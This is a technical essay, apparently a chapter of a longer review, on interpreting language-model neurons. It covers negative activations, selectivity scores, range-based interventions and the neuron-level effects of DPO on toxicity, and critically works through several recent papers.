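A perfect circuit scores 1. The reverse test replaces the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact, and a perfect circuit scores 0 on it. About 200 neurons came close to both scores, counting a neuron separately for each token position where it contributed.

Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were about the same size as those built from neurons, which was surprising because researchers use autoencoders on the assumption that neurons mix too many concepts to serve as units. Neurons had looked worse in earlier work partly because several studies used the entries of the MLP block's output vector, each of which sums contributions from all the neurons. Circuits built from these entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron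 activations. Autoencoder features still had a small advantage over neurons with an older attribution method, but using the simplified network removed it. Neurons may also have benefited from their signs, because one neuron can be positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, while a standard autoencoder needs a feature for each. Arora and colleagues instead suggest that gated blocks may represent more concepts without becoming less sparse.

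The clearest evidence on negative activations comes from asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with attributions above a threshold and picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Thirteen of the 23 neurons were negative on this question, so anyone who had only the descriptions of the positive ends would have misinterpreted more than half of them.

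The groups make sense, as expected, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions. Their interventions are better evidence. They multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant, which could change the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, which concerned the general idea of a state, did not change the top answer.

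They then took a single neuron from the group for naming a capital, number 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of this kind. This makes a negative activation weaker or stronger but never positive. The description of the neuron's negative end is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of the questions, changing the activation in this way was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state, so there is some evidence of existence, meaning and use for this neuron.

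### When different texts suggest different concepts

The descriptions in the Texas circuit come from passages that produce each neuron's most extreme activations, but the question about Dallas may not produce activations that extreme. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attributions often have activations outside the top percentile, where their descriptions may not apply. They also found neurons labelled "bible" that were active on texts with no biblical content.

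The choice of texts causes a related problem. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a unit's most extreme examples can suggest one clear concept in one dataset and a different one in another. Suppose a neuron's activation is −6 on legal contracts, −5 on football reports and near zero on everything else. In a collection of news articles without contracts, the lowest examples will all be about football. In a mixed collection with enough contracts to fill the list, they will all be contracts. Either list alone would suggest that the neuron has a single concept at its negative end.

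Testing the description on new text does not remove the illusion if that text comes from the same collection. A description about football would still predict the lowest activations in unseen news articles well. The test passages of Choi and colleagues have the same mixture of sources as the passages used to generate the descriptions, so they protect against coincidences in a short list but not gaps in the collection.

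The Transluce descriptions have such a gap for arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They measured this by the probability that a neuron's attribution is higher on a problem whose sum ends in a given digit than on one whose sum doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1 when its activation was negative. The description of its negative end is the word "and" before a list, and nobody could have guessed the neuron's role in addition from its extreme texts. The parallel to the illusion is inexact because attribution measures a neuron's effect on the answer, not just its activation.

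The two ends of neuron 10436 in layer 28 also look different in ordinary text and in addition problems. According to the automatic descriptions, which cover ordinary text, the positive end responds to days of the week and the negative end to years such as 2017 or 1797 in texts about American presidents or history. In the addition problems, the positive end was associated with sums ending in 6 (0.808) and the negative end with sums ending in 7 (0.990). The final 7 in the years was a clue to the negative end's role in addition, but the days of the week gave no hint of the positive end's role.

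A description of a neuron's negative end should therefore be tested on moderate activations as well as extreme ones, and on datasets with different content, including the kind of input on which the neuron is supposed to matter. The choice of texts affected the results in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), where a language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a text activated a neuron. One description was based on the neuron's weights, and the other on its 20 top texts from a dataset called the Pile, together with a list of tokens. The two were nearly tied on the top texts of the Pile, but the weight-based description won more clearly on texts ranked 100 to 500 and on texts from a different dataset.

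### Splitting a neuron's weights without using text

The weight-based descriptions come from a method called ROTATE, which interprets a neuron's weights in terms of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding matrix gives one number per token. For an output vector, a positive activation promotes the tokens with the highest numbers, and a negative activation promotes those with the lowest. This gives each end of the neuron's range its own list of tokens, without bias from a dataset.

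In many neurons these lists are a jumble. Avrahamy and colleagues use a statistic called kurtosis to look for simpler directions inside the weight vector. To calculate it, they rescale the token numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and average their fourth powers. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 50 out of 100,000 tokens lie ten standard deviations from the mean and the others are normally distributed, the kurtosis rises to about 7. Because a fourth power is never negative, the result is the same whether those 50 tokens lie at the top or the bottom, so the search does not favour the positive end.

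Starting from a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a direction that singles out a few tokens, the second keeps v close to the original weights, and the constant λ balances the two. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens that stood out in it and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. Together, the channels reproduce the direction of the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

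For each channel, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted the channel's description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the first group activated the neuron significantly more than the second. In two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% and 58% of channels passed, as did 46% and 47% in two layers of Gemma 2 2B. Descriptions based on autoencoder features passed 33% to 49% of the time. Channels taken from unrelated neurons passed 17% to 25% of the time. If these were irrelevant, only about one in 20 should pass at the 5% significance threshold, so passing is weaker evidence than the threshold implies.

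They also removed single channels from a neuron's weights. The activation fell towards zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and barely changed on others. The fall partly follows from how they assigned the texts, since each went to the channel with which its vector had the largest dot product. The small change on other texts is more informative, because it shows that the channels do not interfere much with one another.

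These tests concern the gate weights, which Avrahamy and colleagues chose because the gate is mostly positive. This is true for large values but probably not for most tokens, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan found most gates closed in the gated models they measured. More importantly for the negative end, the linear branch sets the activation's sign when the gate is open. ROTATE's best evidence therefore concerns when a neuron is active rather than what distinguishes its two ends.

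Avrahamy and colleagues used the activation's sign only when they combined the channels into descriptions. They divided the linear branch's channels into two groups by which side of the token distribution had the longer tail. They paired each group with all the gate channels and had a language model write one description for positive activations and one for negative activations. This works when the gate is open, but it would misplace closed-gate cases such as the "again" neuron after "once".

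The judge preferred these descriptions to those from Transluce 63% to 69% of the time on texts ranked 100 to 500. The comparison covered 150 neurons and combined both signs. It may favour broad descriptions, because the judge saw only texts that activated the neuron. A description that lists many themes is more likely to fit such a text, and it is not penalised for including themes the neuron does not respond to.

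ROTATE is most useful for checking descriptions based on text. If a neuron's lowest texts all seem to be about chemistry, its linear branch should have a channel with chemical terms on the negative side. To keep the check fair, a reader should name the channel from its tokens alone, whereas Avrahamy and colleagues also gave their language model the texts that matched each channel best. A missing channel would not prove the theme wrong, because some properties have no characteristic words. For example, a neuron that responds to a token's position in its sentence could have a clear pattern at both ends but no recognisable channel at either. The method also works best in middle and late layers, where the residual stream is closest to the vocabulary, so a missing channel in an early layer is weaker evidence against the theme.

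## How selective neurons are across their whole range

Researchers usually describe one end of a neuron's range from a few dozen texts with extreme activations, but selectivity depends on all inputs, including those that don't contain the concept. They score selectivity in several ways, and one common score detects a concept only at the positive end.

### What average precision leaves out

To calculate average precision, a researcher sorts the inputs from the highest value to the lowest and notes the position of each input that contains the concept. If P inputs contain it and their positions are r₁, r₂, …, r_P, then

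AP = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + P/r_P) / P

Each term is the share of inputs down to that position that contain the concept. The table covers the case where 2 of 10 inputs contain it. The last column gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept has a higher value than a randomly chosen input without it.

| Positions of the two inputs | Average precision | Average precision with the sign reversed | AUROC |
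|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| Random (average) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.5 |

The neuron in the second row separates the concept perfectly, but its score of 0.16 is the lowest possible and well below the average for a random order. Subtracting the score from 1 gives 0.84, which still understates the separation, so the researcher has to sort the inputs in both directions and keep the higher score. This also raises the scores of neurons unrelated to the concept. When 2 of 10 inputs contain the concept, the higher of the two scores averages 0.51 for a random order, so any baseline has to be calculated the same way.

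The AUROC is simpler to correct, because its distance from 0.5 is the same for both signs. A measure that ignores sign would give the first two neurons the same score. The researcher would still need to record the sign, because raising the second neuron's activation would move it away from the values it has when the concept is present. Neither correction helps with the third neuron, for which values in the middle of the range indicate the concept.

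In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used average precision to find neurons that respond to one of the "Big Five" personality traits, mainly in Llama 3 8B. For each neuron, they sorted the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 for each trait, from highest to lowest pre-activation on the last token. A neuron with its 12 lowest values on the extraversion statements would score only 0.12 for extraversion and rank at the bottom for that trait, even though its values separate those statements from all the others. Any set of neurons chosen for a concept by high scores on this measure would leave out such neurons.

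The score also affects how separate the traits appear. When Harada and Hamada took the top tenth of neurons for each trait, the sets overlapped far less than random sets would. But two traits cannot both occupy a neuron's top positions, and a neuron with extraversion at the top and agreeableness at the bottom counts only towards extraversion. Part of the low overlap therefore comes from the score, which misses neurons that two traits share with opposite signs.

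### The values that one concept produces

A ranking also leaves out how far apart the values are. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked at the full distribution of values for each concept. They studied BERT and DistilBERT, two older models that process a whole text at once, along with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The concepts were mainly the labels of five datasets: positive and negative reviews (IMDB and SST2), six emotions (Emotions), four news topics (AG-News) and 14 kinds of encyclopedia subject (DBPedia-14).

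Haider and colleagues use "neurons" for entries of the residual-stream vector, mostly in the penultimate layer, rather than for hidden units of an MLP block. Each entry sums contributions from many MLP hidden units and attention heads, and no activation function limits its negative values. The team recorded activations in GPT-2 and Llama at the token where the model was about to output the label. At that point the vector has to contain whatever the model needs to choose between labels, so some separation is unavoidable. In GPT-2, the distributions for different topics overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6 of 12.

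For a single concept, the values of an entry usually followed a roughly normal distribution. In Llama, the average skewness, which measures asymmetry, was within 0.01 of zero on every dataset, and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The average skewness is weak evidence, because left-skewed and right-skewed entries cancel out. The researchers also compared each entry's cumulative distribution with the normal one and accepted a gap of up to 0.1. Between 91% and almost 100% of entries passed. But an entry could pass, with a gap of about 0.07, even if 3% of a concept's inputs lay five standard deviations below the rest.

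We expect activations in the residual stream to be roughly normally distributed, since sums of many small contributions tend towards a normal distribution. Some neurons in MLP blocks, such as the Wasserstein neurons, do not follow this pattern.

The distributions of different concepts overlap much more in some models than in others. Haider and colleagues measured this overlap with the AUROC for every pair of concepts within a dataset.

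| Model | Dataset | Pairs with less than 25% overlap | Pairs with more than 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |
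| Llama-3.2-3B | AG-News | 17.9% | 28.1% |

In their abstract, Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as minimal. That fits BERT on DBPedia-14 but not Llama, where heavily overlapping pairs of emotions were about nine times as common as clearly separate ones. The models differ in both size and training. The BERT models and GPT-2 had extra training on the labels, whereas Llama only had a few examples in its prompt. Training on the labels may itself push the labels' distributions apart.

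To find out what different parts of a range represent, Haider and colleagues selected texts from the bottom, middle and top of the range for one topic. A language model, knowing which part of the range each group came from, chose the group's shared theme from the dataset's four topic labels. In entry 1525 of Llama, the science and technology texts in the middle of the range were about computer chips. Those at the top leaned towards business, with subscription plans and a stock exchange. The model judged that those at the bottom leaned towards sport and world news, though one of the "sport" texts reports that changing a gene had turned mice into marathon runners. With so few labels to choose from, the model had little chance of finding a different cause for the low values.

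### Altering one concept's range

Haider and colleagues define the range of a concept as

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ is the mean of the entry's values for the concept and σ is their standard deviation. For a normal distribution, this covers 98.8% of the values. They then either set an entry to zero on every input or set it to zero only when its value fell within the target concept's range. They did this to many entries at once: the 50% with the largest average magnitude for the target in BERT and GPT-2, and 30% in Llama.

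The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, for the target concept and for the other concepts in the dataset.

| Model | Dataset | Target, whole entry | Target, range only | Others, whole entry | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT | Emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
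| GPT-2 | AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, altering only the range does nearly as much harm to the target and far less to the other concepts. The result for Llama is much weaker. Llama's accuracy on DBPedia-14 starts at 100%, because the researchers kept only texts it had labelled correctly, and its accuracy on the 13 other categories still falls to about 34%. The intervention comes closer to destroying the model's ability to label the texts than to removing one category.

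The width of the ranges explains much of this. If two concepts have equal standard deviations, their ranges overlap unless their means are more than five standard deviations apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart, 69% of the other concept's values fall within the target concept's range, and the intervention sets those to zero as well.

Almost all the target's values lie in its range, so the range intervention and the whole-entry intervention should harm the target about equally. The range intervention also changes fewer values on other inputs, so less harm there is unsurprising, though not guaranteed. When the target was science and technology in AG-News, GPT-2 lost 8.0 points on the other topics with the range intervention and 2.4 with the whole-entry intervention. Setting an equal number of values to zero outside the target's range would be a better control, because it would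 show whether the location of the range matters or just the number of values changed.

The effects of widening the range are some evidence that location matters. In GPT-2 on AG-News, widening it from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations on either side lowered accuracy on the target topic from 90% to 61%, but accuracy on the other topics fell only from 94.5% to 93.1%. Widening it further to 4.5 standard deviations hardly changed accuracy on the target but lowered accuracy on the other topics to 88%.

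Targeting ranges of values also does less harm to other categories when the intervention on Llama is milder than zeroing. In the published results, averaged over the 14 categories of DBPedia-14, scaling down whole entries lowered the target by 71 points and the other categories by 32. Scaling down only the values in the target's range lowered them by 70 and 23 points, and suppressing values more strongly the closer they are to the concept's mean lowered them by 69 and 19. Because the harm to the target is nearly the same in all three, the smaller harm to other categories is more convincing here than in the results from zeroing.

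Restricting the intervention also preserved more of Llama's general abilities. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8 with the range intervention and to between 11.6 and 12.8 with the whole-entry intervention. But Haider and colleagues measured the ranges on tokens where Llama was about to output a label. Many values in ordinary text probably fall outside these ranges, where the intervention changes nothing.

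Another test used narrower concepts, such as particular pronouns, brackets and verb forms. When the target was "they", setting whole entries to zero lowered Llama's score by 50 points on the target and 40 on the other pronouns. The range intervention lowered it by 61 and 9 points, respectively. These concepts are words that Llama is about to predict, so this test again concerns information close to the output.

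### Ranges on both sides of zero

Haider and colleagues do not report how many of their ranges lie below zero. Some almost certainly do, because residual-stream entries can be negative and the researchers ranked them by average magnitude to include strongly negative ones. This ranking measures size rather than selectivity, so an entry near −10 on every input would rank high for every concept without distinguishing any of them. They found that over 60% of the top-ranked entries in GPT-2 were the same for positive and negative film reviews, but this overlap may partly reflect constant offsets rather than entries that respond to both.

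*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, plots such distributions for Gemma 2 2B. Across the four AG-News topics, one entry's values run from about −20 to 20 and another's from about 120 to 240. Setting the first entry to zero leaves it within its normal range, but setting the second to zero moves it far outside its range.

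Zero has no special role in the residual stream, because a later neuron can use its weights and bias to distinguish 130 from 110 as easily as 10 from −10. The evidence for separate ranges therefore does not show that negative values represent something different from positive ones. The sign of an MLP neuron's activation matters more, because it sets the direction of the neuron's contribution to the residual stream.

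### Separability in neurons and autoencoder features

Fereidouni and colleagues turned the idea of separate distributions into a score. For k concepts, they take the distribution of a neuron's values for each one, f₁ to f_k, and the average of these distributions, M. The score is the Jensen–Shannon distance,

D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

where H is the entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all concepts have the same distribution, D is 0. If the distributions do not overlap at all, D is 1. Reversing the sign of every value leaves D unchanged, and D also detects a concept in the middle of the range, which average precision and the AUROC miss.

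For example, if a neuron's values for two concepts follow equally wide normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, D is 0.40, and the best guess at the concept from the neuron's value would be right 69% of the time. If the means are two standard deviations apart, D is 0.70, and the best guess would be right 84% of the time.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared Gemma's residual-stream entries with the features of two sparse autoencoders, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. The table gives the average of D over all entries or features. Two of the datasets label individual words, by part of speech or by type of name.

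| Dataset | Concepts | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| AG-News | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBPedia-14 | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The base model's scores are low. With only two concepts, a score of 0.37 would mean that their means were about 0.9 standard deviations apart. The comparison is only rough for more than two concepts, but it suggests that a typical entry carries some information about the topic and is a poor guide to it on its own.

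Autoencoder features score higher on every dataset, but the definition of D favours them. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to a single concept. Most autoencoder features are inactive on most tokens, and a feature active on only one text, about sport for example, would count as perfectly separable. This should happen more often in the larger autoencoder, which has four times as many features but a similar number active per token. Counting only features active on a minimum number of texts would show how much of the gap remains.

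They also tested whether higher separability makes a concept easier to remove. They scored each removal by the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average lost on the other concepts. Their own method uses the distributions to estimate the probability that a value came from the target. If a value is twice as likely for sport as for each of the other three topics, the probability is 2/5, and the method multiplies the value by 3/5. This worked better on autoencoder features than on base-model entries in 38 of 40 comparisons, compared with 19 of 40 for setting whole units to zero.

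The clearest result came from AURA, an existing method that dampens neurons according to their AUROC. It did better on autoencoder features than on the base model's neurons in all 40 comparisons. AURA only uses neurons with an AUROC above 0.5, so in the base model it ignores a neuron with an AUROC of 0.02, even though that neuron separates the concept as well as one with 0.98. Autoencoder features cannot be negative, so a concept at the low end of a neuron's range can have its own feature with an AUROC above 0.5. Some of the autoencoder features' advantage may therefore come from AURA ignoring neurons below 0.5. A version that used neurons on both sides of 0.5 could test this.

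### Selectivity and model size

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues study how the selectivity of neurons in MLP blocks changes as models grow. They divide neurons into those that recur in independently trained models, which they call Rosetta neurons, and all others.

To find the shared neurons, they ran pairs of language models on about 10 million tokens of the same text and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had about 40,000 to 2 million neurons each. The number of shared neurons followed

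number shared = c × (total number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their proportion falls by 60%. Vision models gave similar exponents. Untrained networks produced few matches and no consistent growth, so a larger pool of candidates does not explain the trend.

Dravid and colleagues report that the shared neurons become more selective in larger models, increasingly responding to a single concept, while the growing majority of other neurons remain less selective. They base their explanation on superposition, assuming that a few concepts are much more useful for prediction than the rest and that a model always has more concepts than neurons. The most useful concepts get neurons mostly to themselves, which makes those neurons easy to recognise in another model. The remaining concepts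 share neurons in combinations that differ between models. As a model grows, more concepts get their own neurons, but the number that share neurons grows faster.

If this is right, most neurons in a large model mix several concepts, and we cannot expect a different model to have the same pairs of concepts at opposite ends of its neurons' ranges. But the matching method provides little evidence about negative ends. In plain neurons, whose negative range is tiny or absent, large positive activations dominate the correlation. In Qwen2.5's gated neurons, the sign of the activation is partly a convention, so two neurons with the same function can have a correlation of −1, and a search for the highest correlation would miss them. Comparing only the gate branches would avoid this problem but ignore the linear branch.

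Two neurons can also match when only one end responds to the same thing. Suppose two gated neurons both have an activation of +5 on the same 1% of tokens, −5 on a different 1% for each neuron, and zero elsewhere. Their correlation is about 0.5, which could easily be the highest for both. They would then count as one shared neuron, although their negative ends respond to different concepts.

### Whether separate ranges make a neuron readable

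A neuron is readable in the strong sense if we can identify which concept is present from its value. The experiments on ranges show only that values differ between the concepts in a small set. In AG-News, for example, each text has one of four topics, so a value only has to distinguish that topic from three others.

The difference is large in ordinary text. Suppose the mean value for sport is three standard deviations from the mean for everything else. The range for sport then contains 98.8% of the values for sport and 31% of the others. If four topics are equally common, about half the values in this range come from text about sport. If only 1% of the text is about sport, the figure drops to 3%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates concepts only partly, and even a moderate overlap matters much more when a concept is rare.

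Ranges estimated from texts with one label each also don't show what happens when concepts occur together. If sport lowers an entry by 3 and business raises it by 3, an article about a football club's finances may leave the entry near zero. That value could fall in the range for an unrelated third topic. Elhage and colleagues observed the same kind of cancellation in toy networks.

The interventions alter 30% to 50% of the entries together, so they can work even if no single entry is readable on its own. Each entry could carry a little information about the topic, and the combination could still identify it reliably. Fereidouni and colleagues' low separability scores for the base model fit this explanation better than the idea that each entry has a clearly separate band for every concept.

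Ranges still help correct descriptions based only on the highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs with lower activations were often very different from the top examples, which did not reliably predict them. They propose describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of assigning every value to a single concept. A negative weight could then represent a concept that lowers the activation, and two concepts with opposite weights could cancel.

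To test whether a range is readable, a researcher could fix its limits on one dataset, collect every token whose activation falls within it in a varied sample of ordinary text, and count how many contain the concept. For a range at the negative end, the sample should include texts in which the concept occurs alongside another that raises the neuron's value. If the value then falls outside the range, the range identifies the concept only when the concept occurs alone.

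## Concepts spread over positively and negatively active neurons

If single neurons are poor guides to a concept, a model may represent it with many neurons, some with positive activations and some with negative ones. No single neuron's strongest positive or negative activations then need to correspond to the concept. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) measured how much every neuron in four models contributes to one concept, toxic language. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) searched for combinations of neurons without choosing the concepts beforehand.

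### A direction for toxicity

Yang and colleagues compared models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same text, one marked as preferable. It makes the preferred continuation more probable relative to the other while keeping the model close to its original version.

They used DPO to train four models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The models were GPT-2 Medium, which has plain neurons, and the larger Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, which have gated neurons. They then gave each model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse and used a classifier to score the continuations. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25.

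To find out where toxicity is represented, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors:

P(toxic) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the residual-stream vector after the last layer, averaged over a text's tokens, and σ turns any number into a probability. The probes were trained on 561,808 labelled online comments and classified 91% to 96% of unseen comments correctly. Their weights w form a direction in the residual stream, which Yang and colleagues took as the model's representation of toxicity. Subtracting this direction from GPT-2's last-layer vectors lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.310, so the direction affects the output. DPO lowered the score further, to 0.210.

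A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by the component of its output vector along w:

contribution = a × (v · w) / |w|

The output vectors hardly change during DPO (their cosine similarity with the originals is 0.99), so nearly all of the change comes from the activations. In the example below, the component is 0.5 or −0.5 and DPO shifts each activation by 0.1.

| Output vector points | Activation before | Activation after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
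|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Towards toxicity | −2.0 | −2.1 | −1.00 | −1.05 |
| Away from toxicity | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.00 | −1.05 |
| Away from toxicity | −2.0 | −1.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The neuron in the second row has a "toxic" output vector but lowers toxicity, because its activation is negative. Weakening that activation from −2.0 to −1.9 would make the model more toxic. The output vector of the neuron in the last row points away from toxicity, but the neuron raises toxicity because its activation is also negative. Labelling neurons by their output vectors alone would therefore misjudge both.

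In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues labelled a small set of neurons toxic and attributed the effect of DPO to these neurons becoming less active. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), examined the 128 neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose output vectors point most directly towards toxicity. Only 36 of them had a positive average activation before DPO. Setting all 128 to zero lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.409, whereas setting only the 36 to zero lowered it to 0.398. This is consistent with the other 92 slightly reducing toxicity, but a difference of 0.011 without a margin of error is weak evidence.

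The sign of a neuron's average activation can also be misleading. If a GELU neuron has an activation of −0.1 on 19 tokens and 1.5 on the twentieth, its average is −0.02, so it counts as negatively active even though its only large activation is positive.

### How many neurons are negatively active

Each neuron that contributes less to toxicity after DPO has to belong to one of the four groups in the example, so the groups' relative sizes are more informative than the presence of all four in every model. Yang and colleagues define the groups by the neurons' activation before DPO. The second column below covers all of a model's neurons, and the others show how the neurons whose contribution fell divide between the groups.

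| Model | Negative on average | Towards toxicity, positive | Towards toxicity, negative | Away from toxicity, positive | Away from toxicity, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 87.28% | 6.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.96% | 25.4% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.94% | 28.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 28.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.03% | 29.7% | 20.3% | 20.2% | 29.8% |

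Yang and colleagues attribute the large number of negative activations to the small negative outputs of GELU and SiLU. This explanation fits GPT-2, whose plain neurons mostly have pre-activations below zero, but not the other three models, whose neurons are gated. If it is random which end of a gated neuron is positive, half of the neurons should be negative on average. With Llama's 458,752 neurons, the share would typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%, and all three gated models are that close.

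Swapping the two ends also reverses the output vector, so a neuron that points towards toxicity and has a positive activation becomes one that points away and has a negative activation. In gated models these two groups should therefore be equally large, and so should the remaining two, which is almost exactly what the table shows. These models really have only two kinds of neuron, those that add to toxicity and now add less, and those that counteract it and now counteract it more. In GPT-2, where the sign of an activation is not a convention, the four groups are distinct, though the negative activations are all small.

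### How much each group lowers toxicity

The groups' shares of the neurons differ from their shares of the fall in toxicity along the probe direction. In Llama, each group accounts for about a quarter of the fall. In the other three models, most of the fall comes from the two groups that added to toxicity before DPO: neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations, and neurons that point away from it and have negative activations. For GPT-2, Yang and colleagues attribute 69.1% of the fall to these two groups. The toxic neurons in Lee and colleagues' explanation accounted for only 4.9% of the total.

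Some of this pattern is unrelated to toxicity. If DPO slightly weakened all activations, neurons that added to toxicity would add less, and neurons that counteracted it would counteract it less. Yang and colleagues found a positive correlation between a neuron's activation before DPO and how much that activation fell, which is consistent with such weakening. They think the correlation is probably a statistical artefact. It is 0.033 in Llama, where the four groups are about equal, and between 0.098 and 0.347 in the other models, where the neurons that added to toxicity dominate.

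Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether these changes affect the output. In the original model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores. For each row beginning with "and", they kept the earlier groups patched and added another.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
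|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| The 256 that point most towards toxicity | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Towards toxicity, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| and away from toxicity, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| and towards toxicity, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| and away from toxicity, positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
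| The full DPO model, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduce only 2.5% to 24% of the effect of DPO. In the gated models, this test leaves out neurons that have the same function but opposite signs, such as neuron 14671 in layer 25 of Llama, whose output vector promotes swearwords when its activation is negative. Ranking neurons by the magnitude of their cosine with the probe would include both versions, but it would probably not change the conclusion, since even 512 neurons are about 0.1% of those in Llama.

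The drop in score when a group joins the others probably depends on the order in which groups are added, so it may not reflect that group's importance. In Mistral, the first group lowers the score by 0.005 and the second by a further 0.195, although the two are mirror images in a gated model and should have similar effects. A small push away from toxicity may leave the model's choice of words unchanged, while a larger one changes it. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues also patched some groups separately, using another classifier. Patching neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations lowered the score by 0.118, and patching those that point away and have negative activations lowered it by 0.043. Patching both groups lowered it by 0.214, more than the sum of the separate effects.

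Patching all four groups lowers toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral because the groups exclude every neuron whose contribution to toxicity rose. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more. Patching the neurons that contributed more raised GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.853. DPO's effect is therefore the net result of many opposing changes that largely cancel out.

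Yang and colleagues found practically no correlation between the shift in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the shifts as largely random. Random shifts would also lower the contributions of about half the neurons to toxicity. Patching only that half would push the model away from toxicity whether or not the shifts came from training on toxic language. Applying random shifts of the same size and selecting neurons in the same way would show how much of the patching result is due to the selection.

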